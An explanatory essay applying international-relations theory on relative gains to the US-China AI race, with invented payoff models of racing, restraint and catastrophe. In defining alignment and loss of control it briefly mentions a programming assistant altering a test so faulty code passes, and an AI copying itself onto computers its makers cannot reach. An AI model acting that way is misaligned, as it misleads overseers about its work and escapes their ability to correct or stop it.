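# Relative gains and shared losses in the AI competition between the United States and China

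## What is the dispute over relative gains, and why does it matter for AI?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and two fears shape their competition. One is that the rival will build very powerful AI, keep it under control and use it to dominate. The other is that someone in either country will build AI that nobody can control, harming both countries. A government that mainly fears its rival has reason to hurry, keep its methods secret and spend less time on testing, while one that mainly fears uncontrolled AI has reason to slow down and to accept limits if its rival does too.

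In the 1980s, scholars of international relations disagreed about what states want from cooperation. *Absolute gains* are what a state gains from an arrangement, whatever others gain. *Relative gains* are what it gains compared with a rival. Suppose a trade treaty would make one country richer by $25 billion a year and its partner richer by $60 billion. The first country would make an absolute gain but lose ground to its partner, so it would have to decide which matters more. A limit on AI development raises the same question, because it may set one rival back more than the other even if it makes both safer.

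### Anarchy and the two schools

Both sides of the dispute start from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. The term does not imply chaos, as it does in everyday speech. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and the police can enforce the court's ruling. A state has no comparable authority to turn to when a treaty partner cheats or another state attacks it.

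Neorealism is the theory that anarchy limits cooperation by making states guard their security and their position against other states. In its best-known statement, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz imagines two states dividing a gain two to one. The state with the larger share may spend the difference on a policy meant to damage or destroy the other, so insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" before they ask whether both will gain. *Which synthesis?* (Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, 2010) quotes this passage at length. On this view, even a large benefit may not be enough to make a state cooperate, because it also buys the state's partner more weapons.

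Neoliberal institutionalism is the theory that states mainly seek absolute gains and that institutions can make cooperation last by reducing cheating. In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane (1984) accepted much of the realists' picture of the world but argued that their pessimism did not follow from it. Robert Axelrod and Keohane developed the argument in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). They saw the main obstacle to cooperation as cheating, in which a state agrees to a deal, takes the benefits and then breaks its commitments.

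The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's essay last updated in January 2025, gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Whatever the other player does, a player loses less by defecting (0 instead of 1, or 5 instead of 10), so two sensible players both defect and lose 5 each instead of 1. Over three rounds, each loses 15 instead of 3.

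Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. This works best when nobody knows which round will be the last, since a player can cheat in a known last round without being punished later. Neoliberals conclude that cooperation is easier when the temptation to cheat is small, the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, and each can see what the others are doing. Institutions can help with monitoring through inspections and regular reports, which make cheating easier to spot and punish.

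Joseph Grieco (1988) replied for the realists in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that cheating is only one of two obstacles to cooperation. In Grieco's account, the other is that states are "defensive positionalists", which want above all to stop others from gaining on them. A state might refuse a deal even if it were certain that its partner would keep every promise, because the deal would make the partner relatively stronger. Inspections can't solve this problem, since the partner may later become an enemy and, under anarchy, nobody can guarantee otherwise.

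### The formula and a refused deal

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff from the deal and W is its partner's. The letter k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains, or the weight it gives the gap between the two payoffs. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, U equals V and the state cares only about absolute gains. If k is 1, each unit of the partner's lead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, though lower than between adversaries.

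Under the trade treaty, the state would gain $25 billion a year and its partner $60 billion, a gap of $35 billion. These figures come from *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), a critique of the formula. If k is 0.8, the state subtracts 0.8 × 35 = 28 from its own gain of 25, so U is −3. It refuses, and gives up $25 billion a year to keep its partner from getting $60 billion. If k is 0.7, it subtracts 24.5, so U is 0.5 and the state signs. The decision changes when k equals V divided by (W − V), here 25/35 or about 0.71. In Waltz's two-to-one division, the gap is as large as the smaller share, so this turning point is 1.

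The partner values the treaty at more than its own gain of 60 because it counts the gap in its favor as a bonus. With the same k of 0.8, the treaty is worth 60 + 28 = 88 to the partner. Such talks are hard partly because of this asymmetry, since a side that looks more eager gives the other more reason to wonder why.

(The W in this formula is the partner's payoff. It has nothing to do with the *winner's advantage*, which one model of AI competition also writes as W, and which measures how much worse off the loser of a safe race is than the winner.)

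Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula is less strict than his wording. Grieco wrote that a state that expects its partner to gain more "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment". Read strictly, that rules out the treaty at any k, since 60 is more than 25. The formula allows the treaty whenever k is below 0.71. Lieshout counted this as a defect because the formula did not express what Grieco intended. It looks more like an improvement, because a rule under which any gap prevents a deal would exclude most of the cooperation that actually takes place, while a weight that can vary can account for both the treaties that states sign and the ones they refuse.

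Lieshout's other objection is more damaging and matters more for AI. The formula measures gains from zero, as though refusing the deal left the state where it was, but refusal is sometimes dangerous. In Lieshout's example, a state dislikes how much a potential ally would gain from an alliance, but joins anyway because a common enemy would otherwise certainly destroy it. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to say first what would happen without a deal. This is usually uncontroversial in a trade negotiation, but it may be most of what people disagree about in a race to build AI.

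### Is a concern for relative gains a cause or an effect?

In the formula, k looks like a fixed trait, as if some states were simply more jealous than others. Robert Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, doubted that a state's preferences must contain a separate term for relative gains, though such a term may suit some models. A state might care only about its own welfare and still behave jealously, because a stronger neighbour could later take that welfare away. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* concludes that how much a state worries about relative gains depends on how secure it is, so the worry needs to be explained rather than assumed. The same essay criticises realists and liberals for mostly debating each other's assumptions, which evidence about behaviour could not settle.

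This seems right, but the formula is still useful if we read a high k as a judgement that a rival could use its extra gains to do harm. That judgement can be mistaken or go out of date. It can also vary by issue, so a government may have a low k towards a country when negotiating over soybeans and a high one when negotiating over missiles.

The main disputants had moved some way towards this position by the time of their three-way exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Snidal had already argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and Powell had argued that much depends on how much a state would lose by using force. Grieco thought that Snidal had sidestepped the realist case in his model and that Powell had left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Both replied that they were building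 on elements of the two schools.

Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi went further and argued that relative gains are not a separate obstacle, because a state that gains too much can pay some of it back. If the partner in the trade example hands over $2 billion, the payoffs become 27 and 58 and the gap shrinks to 31. With k at 0.8, the treaty is now worth 27 − 24.8 = 2.2 to the state that had refused it. A small payment is enough because each dollar transferred narrows the gap by two. But the state has to believe that the payment will arrive, which raises the neoliberals' problem of cheating again.

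Their test case is the rivalry between Austria and Prussia in the late eighteenth century, which they chose because both courts watched each other's gains obsessively. In 1772 the two powers joined Russia in dividing part of Poland among themselves. The Austrian chancellor, Kaunitz, demanded "perfect equality" of gains, and the negotiators spent most of their time haggling over what each share was worth. They succeeded because they could adjust the size of each share and all three powers took their land on an agreed date. In the same decade Austria wanted Bavaria and Prussia wanted the principalities of Ansbach and Bayreuth. A swap would have suited both, but they reached no bargain because each was waiting for a childless ruler to die, nobody could know which ruler would die first, and neither court trusted the other to return the favour years later.

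The history supports the claim that compensation can reduce fears about relative gains, at least for land. Grieco conceded that compensation sometimes works, but replied that the interesting question is why it so often doesn't. It is less clear whether compensation would work for other goods. Land can be divided and measured, while a lead in a new technology may be hard to measure and even harder to give back.

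### What makes AI a special case

Unlike trade or territory, AI may itself harm the country that wins the competition for it.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to do reliably what the people running it intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems instead of writing out their rules of behaviour. They have a computer tune a large network of adjustable numbers on enormous amounts of text and other data, then tune it further by rewarding the answers and actions they want. The resulting system can be extremely capable, but nobody has directly specified what it will do in situations that the training did not cover. It may also learn to get the reward without doing the job, as when a programming assistant alters a test so that faulty code passes. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI that serves humanity or acts ethically. The narrower sense matters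 here, where controllable AI means AI that reliably does what the state or company running it intends. An AI that faithfully helps a hostile government is aligned in this sense, and is what that government's rivals fear.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. If a system misbehaves and its operators switch it off, that is an accident, possibly a bad one, rather than a loss of control. Control could be lost suddenly, for instance if a system copied itself onto computers that its makers could not reach, or slowly, if companies and armies handed over so many decisions that nobody could take them back. Researchers disagree a good deal about how likely any of this is and how bad it would be. The worst case they discuss is human extinction. Loss of control matters for relations between states because the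 harm could spread beyond the country that built the system. If it falls on both rivals, whichever of them made the mistake, it is a *shared loss*.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. Superintelligence raises the stakes of both fears. If it obeyed its owners, it might give them a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. If it did not obey, people trying to stop it would face a system better than they are at planning, persuasion and computer security. An AI that is good at AI research could also help to build its successor, so a lead of a few months might grow quickly, and the time for noticing mistakes might shrink.

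The possibility of a decisive advantage also weakens the neoliberal remedy. Cheating is unattractive in a repeated game because the victim can punish it in later rounds. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues, without reference to AI, that it becomes a different game once a player can destroy its opponent for good. If a government believes, even wrongly, that the winner of the AI race could leave its rival unable to respond, it may doubt that future rounds will deter cheating and act accordingly.

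### Three ways to lose, and the question

From the point of view of one government, the competition can end badly in three ways.

A state's *positional stake* is what it stands to lose if its rival wins with controllable AI. The stake could be modest, such as a smaller share of world markets, or it could be the state's independence. The rival gains in this outcome, and the harm to the state comes entirely from the gap between them. Saying that "the rival wins" is a simplification. International relations theory treats a state as a single actor, but private companies build most advanced AI, and a government has to obtain it through contracts or by law.

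People may lose control of AI. In that case there may be no winner, and it makes no difference to the victims which country built the system. A government can cause a loss of control by moving too fast itself, whereas it cannot cause a rival's victory that way.

The rivals may also go to war before anyone has built the AI they fear. A state that expects to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories while it still can, and the rival might strike back. War hurts both sides, though seldom equally. The risk of war should be weighed separately, because racing may increase it, and so may an agreement that one side suspects the other of breaking.

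The question is when a rival's victory weighs more in a government's choice than loss of control does. It is a question about choice, so it is not enough to ask which outcome is worse. A government also has to ask how much its own conduct changes the odds. Suppose that racing, compared with restraint, makes the rival's victory less likely by some amount *a* and makes loss of control more likely by some amount *b*. Leaving war aside, the rival's victory weighs more when

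*a* × (positional stake) > *b* × (harm from loss of control).

Some invented numbers show why the likelihoods matter as much as the harms. Suppose a government judges loss of control to be ten times as bad as a rival's victory, so the harms are 10 and 1. If it believes that racing cuts the chance of the rival's victory by 20 percentage points and adds 1 point to the chance of losing control, racing prevents an expected harm of 0.20 and adds one of 0.10, so the government races. If it believes that racing adds 3 points instead, the added harm is 0.30 and it holds back, even though it still judges each outcome to be as bad as before.

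## Under what conditions do relative gains block cooperation?

Grieco's formula shows that a high enough k will stop a state from signing a deal that would benefit it, but it doesn't explain what makes k high. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a relevant model in 1991. Snidal varied the number of states, and Powell varied the cost of war.

### Two states

Snidal started with two states that care about absolute gains and then gave relative gains more weight. In an invented example, two countries each decide whether to share their research on a new disease. If both share, each gains 4, and if neither does, each gains 2 from working alone. If only one shares, it gains nothing, because it has given away discoveries it could have patented, while the other gains 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A country that expects its partner to share gains more by sharing too (4 rather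 than 3), so the two countries need only reassure each other that they will share.

Now suppose each country subtracts k times the gap, as in Grieco's formula. When both share or neither does, there is no gap, so those payoffs stay at 4 and 2. A country that holds back while its partner shares now gets 3 + 3k, because its lead of 3 adds 3k to its payoff, and the partner gets −3k. Once k passes one-third, holding back against a partner that shares yields more than the 4 from sharing. Each country then does better by holding back whatever the other does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

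Repeating the game still helps, but less and less as k rises. At a k of 0.5, a country that cheats gets 4.5 instead of 4, then loses 2 in every later round if its partner stops sharing, so one later round more than cancels the gain. At a k of 3, the cheating country gets 12 instead of 4, and it takes four later rounds to cancel the gain. If the countries cared only about the gap, sharing together would be worth no more to them than both holding back, and no number of rounds would make them cooperate.

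If the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, any k above zero makes the dilemma worse. In milder games such as this one, a concern for relative gains doesn't change what the states do until it passes a threshold. Snidal therefore did not conclude that relative gains ruin cooperation between every pair of states.

### More than two states

In the trade treaty described earlier, one state gained $25 billion a year and its partner $60 billion, and the first state refused if its k was above 0.71. That calculation included only these two states. If there is also a bystander that gains nothing from the treaty, and the first state compares itself with the average of the others, that average is $30 billion. The gap shrinks from $35 billion to $5 billion, and the state signs unless its k is above 5. With two such bystanders, the average is $20 billion, which is less than the state's own gain, so the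 treaty improves its relative position and it signs however high its k is.

Bystanders also make refusing less attractive. If the partner can sign the same treaty with a single bystander instead, the state that refused gains nothing while the other two gain 60 and 25, an average of 42.5. With a k of 0.8, refusing is worth −34 to the state and signing is worth 21. In this case, concern for relative gains gives the state a reason to cooperate, because it would otherwise fall behind both of the others.

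Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, reached a similar view from two cases, Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and US trade with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative economic gains do not matter very much when there are several great powers. Alliances among several powers can shift, so a state that cuts off trade with one of them can't count on ending up safer. An economic quarrel may also make a dangerous country more dangerous. Both pairs of countries later went to war with each other, however, so the cases are better evidence that governments can set relative gains aside than that they are wise to do so.

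### Which case does AI resemble?

The arithmetic above gives every other state equal weight, which few governments would do. If a state gives 90 per cent of the weight to its treaty partner and the rest to bystanders that gain nothing, it compares its own gain with a weighted average of 54. The gap is 29, so the state refuses once its k passes 0.86, only slightly above the threshold of 0.71 in a world with two states. If it gives the partner half the weight, the threshold rises to 5. The result therefore depends on how many states could do serious harm, and adding small or friendly ones changes little.

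The competition over the most powerful AI systems looks closer to Snidal's case of two states, because the United States and China lead and each measures itself mainly against the other. Other countries matter, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but they could not easily replace either leader in an agreement. If the United States won't buy China's cars, China can sell them to Brazil, but a Brazilian promise not to build superintelligence would do little to reassure Beijing. A leader that refuses to accept limits therefore runs little risk that its rival will make the same deal with another country.

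The market for ordinary AI products, such as translation or accounting software, is closer to the case of many states, because it has many buyers and sellers and there is little anyone could do with a lead. The two governments might therefore cooperate on technical standards for these products while refusing to discuss their most advanced AI systems.

More countries may catch up. By Snidal's reasoning, this would weaken the concern for relative gains. But it would also make an agreement harder to enforce because, as Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note, cheating is harder to detect and punish when many states take part. For an agreement to limit AI, the difficulty of enforcement could easily matter more, since a single country that secretly broke the limits might endanger all the others.

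### The cost of war

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, modelled states that want only absolute gains but behave differently because they face different constraints. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with how economists treat companies. A company wants profit whether it is a monopoly or one of a hundred competitors, but sets prices differently in the two cases.

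In Powell's model, the cost of using force is the most important constraint. A simple two-period example with invented numbers shows why. In the first period, states A and B can sign a deal that gives A 10 and B 30. In the second, they share something worth 100, such as the trade of a region between them, and each gets half unless one attacks. The winner of a war takes the whole 100, and fighting costs each side a fixed amount. The states start out equally strong, so attacking would bring either of them 50 on average, minus the cost of the war. Neither attacks, because each gets 50 without fighting.

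The deal changes this, because B can spend its larger gain on weapons. If each unit of the gap between their gains adds one percentage point to B's chance of winning, the gap of 20 raises that chance from 50 to 70 per cent. An attack now brings B 70 minus the cost of war, so B attacks if that cost is less than 20. A has to take this into account before signing.

| Cost of war to each side | B's return from attacking | What B does | A's total if it signs | A's total if it refuses |
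|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | Attacks | 35 | 50 |
| 15 | 55 | Attacks | 25 | 50 |
| 25 | 45 | Keeps the peace | 60 | 50 |

A refuses the deal when war costs 5 or 15 and signs when it costs 25. Only the cost of war has changed, and A seeks the largest total for itself each time. An observer who knew only Grieco's formula would infer that A's k was above 0.5 when it refused and below 0.5 when it signed, and might wrongly conclude that A had come to care less about relative gains. Because one model can produce both outcomes, Powell could present many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism as special cases of a single model, in which states behave much as neoliberals expect when the cost of using force is high and much as neorealists expect when it is low.

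The gap can harm A even if no war breaks out. If war causes a loss of 5, B can demand 15 from A in exchange for not attacking, because an attack would give B 65 instead of 50. A would then get 35 in the second period and 45 in total, and would have done better to refuse the first-period deal.

The condition for an attack in this example has four parts:

gap in gains × added chance of victory per unit of gap × value of what they could fight over > cost of war

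With the numbers above, the left side is 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20. If the gains were hard to turn into weapons, so that each unit added only a tenth of a percentage point, the left side would be 2, and B would leave A alone unless it expected to lose very little by fighting. A gap of 20 may therefore be harmless in wheat output but dangerous in missile output.

A state that is losing ground can also raise military spending to meet the growing threat. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi cite James Morrow, who pointed out in 1997 that because of this option, a concern for relative gains should block peacetime trade between rivals only in unusual circumstances. If war costs 15, A could sign the deal, spend 6 of its 10 on defence and reduce the gap that matters to 14. If B did not spend more in reply, it would no longer gain from attacking, and A would end up with 54 instead of 50. But rearming takes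 time, so it would help less against a rival whose lead could become decisive within months, as some people expect with advanced AI.

### Gains that build on each other

The example has a single deal, but rivals usually deal with each other for years. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) studies two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next period. A state that gives up a province also loses some of its power to hold on to the rest of its territory.

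Small concessions can therefore add up to a dangerous one. Imagine that A and B sign a series of deals, each of which adds 2 to the gap, and that fighting a war would mean losses of 15 for B. No single deal would tempt B to attack, but after the eighth the gap is 16, and B would gain more than it lost by attacking. If A looks ahead, it has to stop signing well before then, and it may turn down a deal that looks trivial to outsiders.

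A gap can also grow without any further deals. If it starts at 2 and doubles every period, it reaches 16 in the fourth. Gaps in territory seldom grow this way, but a gap in AI might, because a country with better AI can use it to do AI research. Even a small advantage from an agreement could then matter a lot. But a gap can also close by itself if the country that is behind can copy the leader's work at a fraction of the cost. A government's k for AI ought to depend heavily on which of these effects it expects to be stronger.

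### Grieco's objections

In the 1993 exchange, as Grieco and colleagues record, Snidal responded to the charge that he had sidestepped the realist case by offering a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that troubled Grieco. The proof settles the mathematical question, but it can't establish how many states a worried government is watching.

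Grieco thought more highly of Powell's model, which he called constructive, but he found that it left out some sources of sensitivity to relative gains. His 1988 article had already named several of them. He argued that a state's k should be higher if its partner is a long-time adversary, if its own power is declining, if the issue concerns security, and if the gains can easily be turned into other kinds of power. Powell's reply discussed the value of making different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

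Much of Grieco's list fits Powell's framework. An old adversary seems more likely to use force, and a declining state has more to fear from the next period. Both are reasons for a state to expect harm from a gap in gains, even if it doesn't dislike the gap for its own sake.

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) tested how much weight people give to relative gains. The weight varied with the opponent and the situation, as Powell would expect, but also with people's own beliefs. Some people aimed for an equal split, which neither school assumes. If leaders differ in the same way, two governments in the same position could have quite different values of k, and a change of leader could suddenly alter a country's k.

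### A problem of promises

In the earlier deal between A and B, A refuses when war costs 15, and each state ends up with 50. If B could bind itself not to attack, A would sign and end up with 60, and B would end up with 80. B would like to promise this and might fully intend to keep its word. But once B has collected its 30 from the deal, an attack would bring it 55 and peace only 50. A can see this in advance, so the promise doesn't persuade it to sign, and both states miss the gains from the deal.

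This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have a reason to break its promise and cannot bind itself to keep it. Some scholars argue that the dispute over relative gains misdescribes such problems. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* criticises both realists and liberals for saying too little about how commitments fail. Realists tend to blame anarchy, but anarchy is always present, so it can't explain why states reach some deals and not others. Liberals tend to invoke institutions without explaining how institutions would make a promise believable.

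The objection is a good one, and it brings the two schools closer together, since B's attack is a kind of cheating. But this kind is unusually hard to deter. In an ordinary repeated game, the victim punishes the cheat in the next round. Here the deal itself makes the victim weaker, so by the time B breaks its promise, A may no longer be able to punish it.

Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, following work by Otto Keck, give four conditions that must all hold before relative gains make a deal impossible. The state's concern for relative gains must outweigh its absolute gain, the gains must be hard to divide without upsetting the balance, the side that gains more must be unable to compensate the other, and there must be no deal on another issue that would even things out. If B compensates A with 3 of its 30, for example, the gains become 13 and 27 and the gap falls to 14. An attack is then no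 longer worthwhile, and both states do far better than they would without a deal.

B has to make the payment of 3 before it grows stronger or at the same time, because afterwards it could keep the money. Austria and Prussia ran into this difficulty over Bavaria. In January 1778, after the Bavarian ruler died, Austria pressed his successor into giving up a third of the country and sent in troops at once, without waiting for a bargain. Frederick of Prussia, who might have accepted Ansbach and Bayreuth as compensation, prepared to fight instead.

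Negotiators should therefore focus more on the size and timing of each side's share than on persuading a rival to care less about relative gains. But when gains are hard to divide and arrive suddenly, negotiators can do little about size or timing, and relative gains will block cooperation, as neorealists predict.

Some benefits also reach countries that contribute nothing. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi report Frank Grundig's 2006 finding that relative gains obstruct cooperation on such benefits more than they obstruct trade. A state can close its market to a partner that is gaining too much, but it can't shut that partner out of a stable climate. Protection against a loss of control over AI would be more like a stable climate than a market, because it would also cover countries that sacrificed nothing for it.

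### Evidence from trade and technology talks

Grieco's main evidence comes from trade between allies. *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) examines the codes on non-tariff barriers that governments agreed to in the Tokyo Round, a series of world trade talks that ended in 1979. Non-tariff barriers are rules that keep out foreign goods without taxing them, such as a product standard that only local companies meet or a policy of buying telephones only from a national manufacturer. For the years 1980 to 1987, Grieco looked at how well governments complied with the codes, how they settled disputes and how far they got in writing further rules. He then asked whether neorealism or neoliberal institutionalism better explained the record.

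Grieco concluded that realism explained the codes better than neoliberalism did, because governments often held back from arrangements that would have benefited them all for fear that their partners would benefit more. The codes should have been a good case for neoliberalism, since the United States and the countries of Western Europe were allies with good reason to expect decades of further trade, and they had written rules and procedures for handling complaints. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, quotes Grieco's wider claim that institutions come under strain, and may even collapse, when their members don't share the gains and burdens in a balanced way.

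This is hard to reconcile with Powell's model, because officials in Brussels did not expect an American invasion. If Grieco was right about the motive, k can be well above zero even where force is out of the question. But the motive is hard to establish because, as Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi point out, a government that wants the largest possible share for itself will bargain in much the same way as one that fears falling behind. Liberman criticized earlier studies of relative gains for not separating policies meant to make a country safer from policies meant to make it richer.

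Milner objected that this literature largely ignored domestic politics. A ministry that bars foreign companies from bidding for telephone contracts may be thinking about the balance of power, or it may be protecting a manufacturer with ten thousand workers and allies in parliament. The trade codes are therefore decent evidence that an uneven division of gains makes cooperation harder, but much weaker evidence that fear for national security is the reason.

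Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of the US response to Japanese industrial policy is useful here because it compared one government's decisions about one rival on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, but it was catching up fast in advanced industries, and many Americans feared it would overtake them. Mastanduno found that concern about Japan's relative gains affected US policy unevenly.

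In 1989 the United States reopened an agreement to develop the FSX fighter with Japan, to limit the technology that Japan would receive. It also pressed the Japanese government to let foreign companies compete to supply its satellites. But the administration of George H. W. Bush rejected calls for a government programme to match Japan's in television. The rival was the same in all three cases and the balance of power had hardly changed between them, so neither can explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that senior American officials were willing to bargain hard over a military aircraft but disliked the idea of the government picking winners in consumer electronics. This supports Milner's point that what a state does about relative gains depends partly on who is in charge and what they believe about the economy.

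The television case also shows how hard it can be to know which gains will matter. Cynthia Beltz, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that planners can count a foreign army's tanks but can't predict what consumers will want from products that don't exist yet. Japan had invested heavily in an analogue system, which digital television soon made obsolete. If the American government had acted on its fear of falling behind, it would have spent a great deal of money to keep up with Japan in analogue television.

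### What raises k

The models and the cases suggest four conditions under which a state will give more weight to relative gains.

- It has few rivals that could seriously harm it. In advanced AI, the United States and China each have one that matters far more than the rest.
- The gains convert easily into military power. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software can help to defend a bank or to attack a power grid, whereas one that recommends films has little military use.
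- Force is cheap to use. Two countries with nuclear weapons can normally expect a war between them to be ruinous, which should keep k down unless AI changes that expectation.
- The gains accumulate. A lead in AI would be more worrying if it helped the leader to pull further ahead, and less so if others could copy each advance within a few months.

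## How does a state that counts relative gains weigh a loss that both sides suffer?

The factors that raise k all concern a rival getting ahead, but a loss of control over AI might leave neither state ahead. In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), a catastrophe that gives both states a payoff of −20 makes V and W equal, so U is −20 whatever the value of k. A state that cares a great deal about its rival's gains therefore rates the catastrophe itself the same as a state that doesn't care about them.

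The two states may still take very different risks to achieve or avoid other outcomes. A high k doesn't change the value of the catastrophe, but it makes victory look better and defeat look worse, so the catastrophe can seem small by comparison.

### An invented example

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If one wins the race and keeps its AI under control, it gets 10 and the loser gets 2, because some benefits, such as new medicines, reach the loser. If both hold back, each gets 6. If either state loses control of its AI, each gets −20.

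| Outcome | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe win | 10 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| Safe loss | 2 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −38 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Catastrophe | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If both race and are evenly matched, each is as likely to win as to lose. Winning adds 8k to a state's payoff and losing subtracts 8k, so on average the relative terms cancel. A safe race is then worth 6, the same as restraint. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the joint race is worth

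6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p

This expression does not contain k. At a risk of 10 per cent the race is worth 3.4, and at any risk above zero it is worth less than restraint, however high the state's k is.

This result assumes that restraint is worth as much as a safe race is on average. If holding back delayed so many cures and so much growth that it was worth only 5, the states would accept a risk of up to 1/26, or about 4 per cent, to race together. They would do so for the absolute gain, and k would still make no difference.

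Racing against a rival that holds back is another matter. Suppose the racer then wins 80 per cent of the time. If nobody loses control, its expected payoff is

0.8(10 + 8k) + 0.2(2 − 8k) = 8.4 + 4.8k

The racer gets this with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p. Racing beats the 6 from joint restraint as long as p stays below

p = (2.4 + 4.8k) / (28.4 + 4.8k)

With k at 0, the state accepts a risk of catastrophe of up to about 8.5 per cent. This limit rises to 22 per cent with k at 1, 50 per cent with k at 5 and 90 per cent with k at 50, and it approaches 100 per cent as k grows further. The temptation is therefore to race alone. It also depends on how confident the state is of winning. With k at 1, a state that expects to win only 60 per cent of the time accepts a risk of no more than 8.5 per cent.

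The limit is a seemingly absurd 100 per cent because a state that cares only about the gap has no reason to prefer peace to ruin if both leave it level with its rival. For such a state, even a tiny chance of a safe win is worth the risk of ruin.

### Which game are the two states playing?

The example helps explain why writers who agree that a race would be dangerous disagree about its structure. Suppose a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whether one state races or both do. A state with a k of 0 gets 4.1 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same. This is an assurance game, like Snidal's case of two countries sharing medical research. A state with a k of 1 gets 8.2 from racing alone, so it races even if it trusts its rival to hold back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a state that expects its rival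 to race does better by racing too, because if it held back it would face the same risk of catastrophe and would probably lose the race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the competition for superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets nothing. They include loss of control, war and the collapse of democracy at home among the dangers of racing, and conclude that neither the United States nor China would want to race if it could be sure the other was holding back.

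Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, approach the same conclusion in steps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best people at all kinds of thinking.) They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they attribute to those who favour racing. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the added risks, then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. After these changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the particular numbers.

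A government's ranking of the outcomes depends on k as well as on the risks, and neither work includes a term for k. A government could accept every danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and still rank racing alone first, if it valued being ahead for its own sake. Whether a realist government would do so depends on why realists think states care about being ahead.

### Survival comes before position

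Taken literally, Grieco's formula implies that a state with a high enough k would rather be destroyed along with its rival than survive in second place, a conclusion neorealists would reject. A safe loss is worth 2 − 8k, which falls below −20, the value of mutual destruction, once k passes 2.75.

Neorealists usually treat a state's relative position as a means to survival, not as something more valuable than survival. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), John Mearsheimer explains that Waltz assumed states mainly want to survive and deduced that they would care about the balance of power. Being somewhat stronger than its potential rivals improves a state's chances of survival. Waltz wrote in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that power is a "possibly useful means" and that a state runs risks if it has too little or too much of it.

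According to lecture slides from an MIT course, Waltz thought states want as much power as their security requires, while Mearsheimer thinks they want as much as they can get. But both derive the pursuit of power from the wish to survive under anarchy. On either view, a state that takes a large risk of extinction to improve its position endangers the survival that its power is meant to protect.

We can represent this priority in the example by making the catastrophe worse. If each state loses L instead of 20, the highest risk that a lone racer accepts becomes (2.4 + 4.8k) / (8.4 + L + 4.8k).

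| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Risk accepted if k = 0 | If k = 1 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5% | 22% | 50% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

For any fixed k, the risk a state will accept falls towards zero as L grows. If no improvement in rank can make up for any added chance of extinction, a state with a restrained rival won't race at all.

The political scientist Nathan Sears, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, argued that states cannot exist without humanity, so a threat to humanity threatens every state's survival, and realism implies that states should try to eliminate it. He saw their failure to do so as a challenge to realism or a sign of an inconsistency within it.

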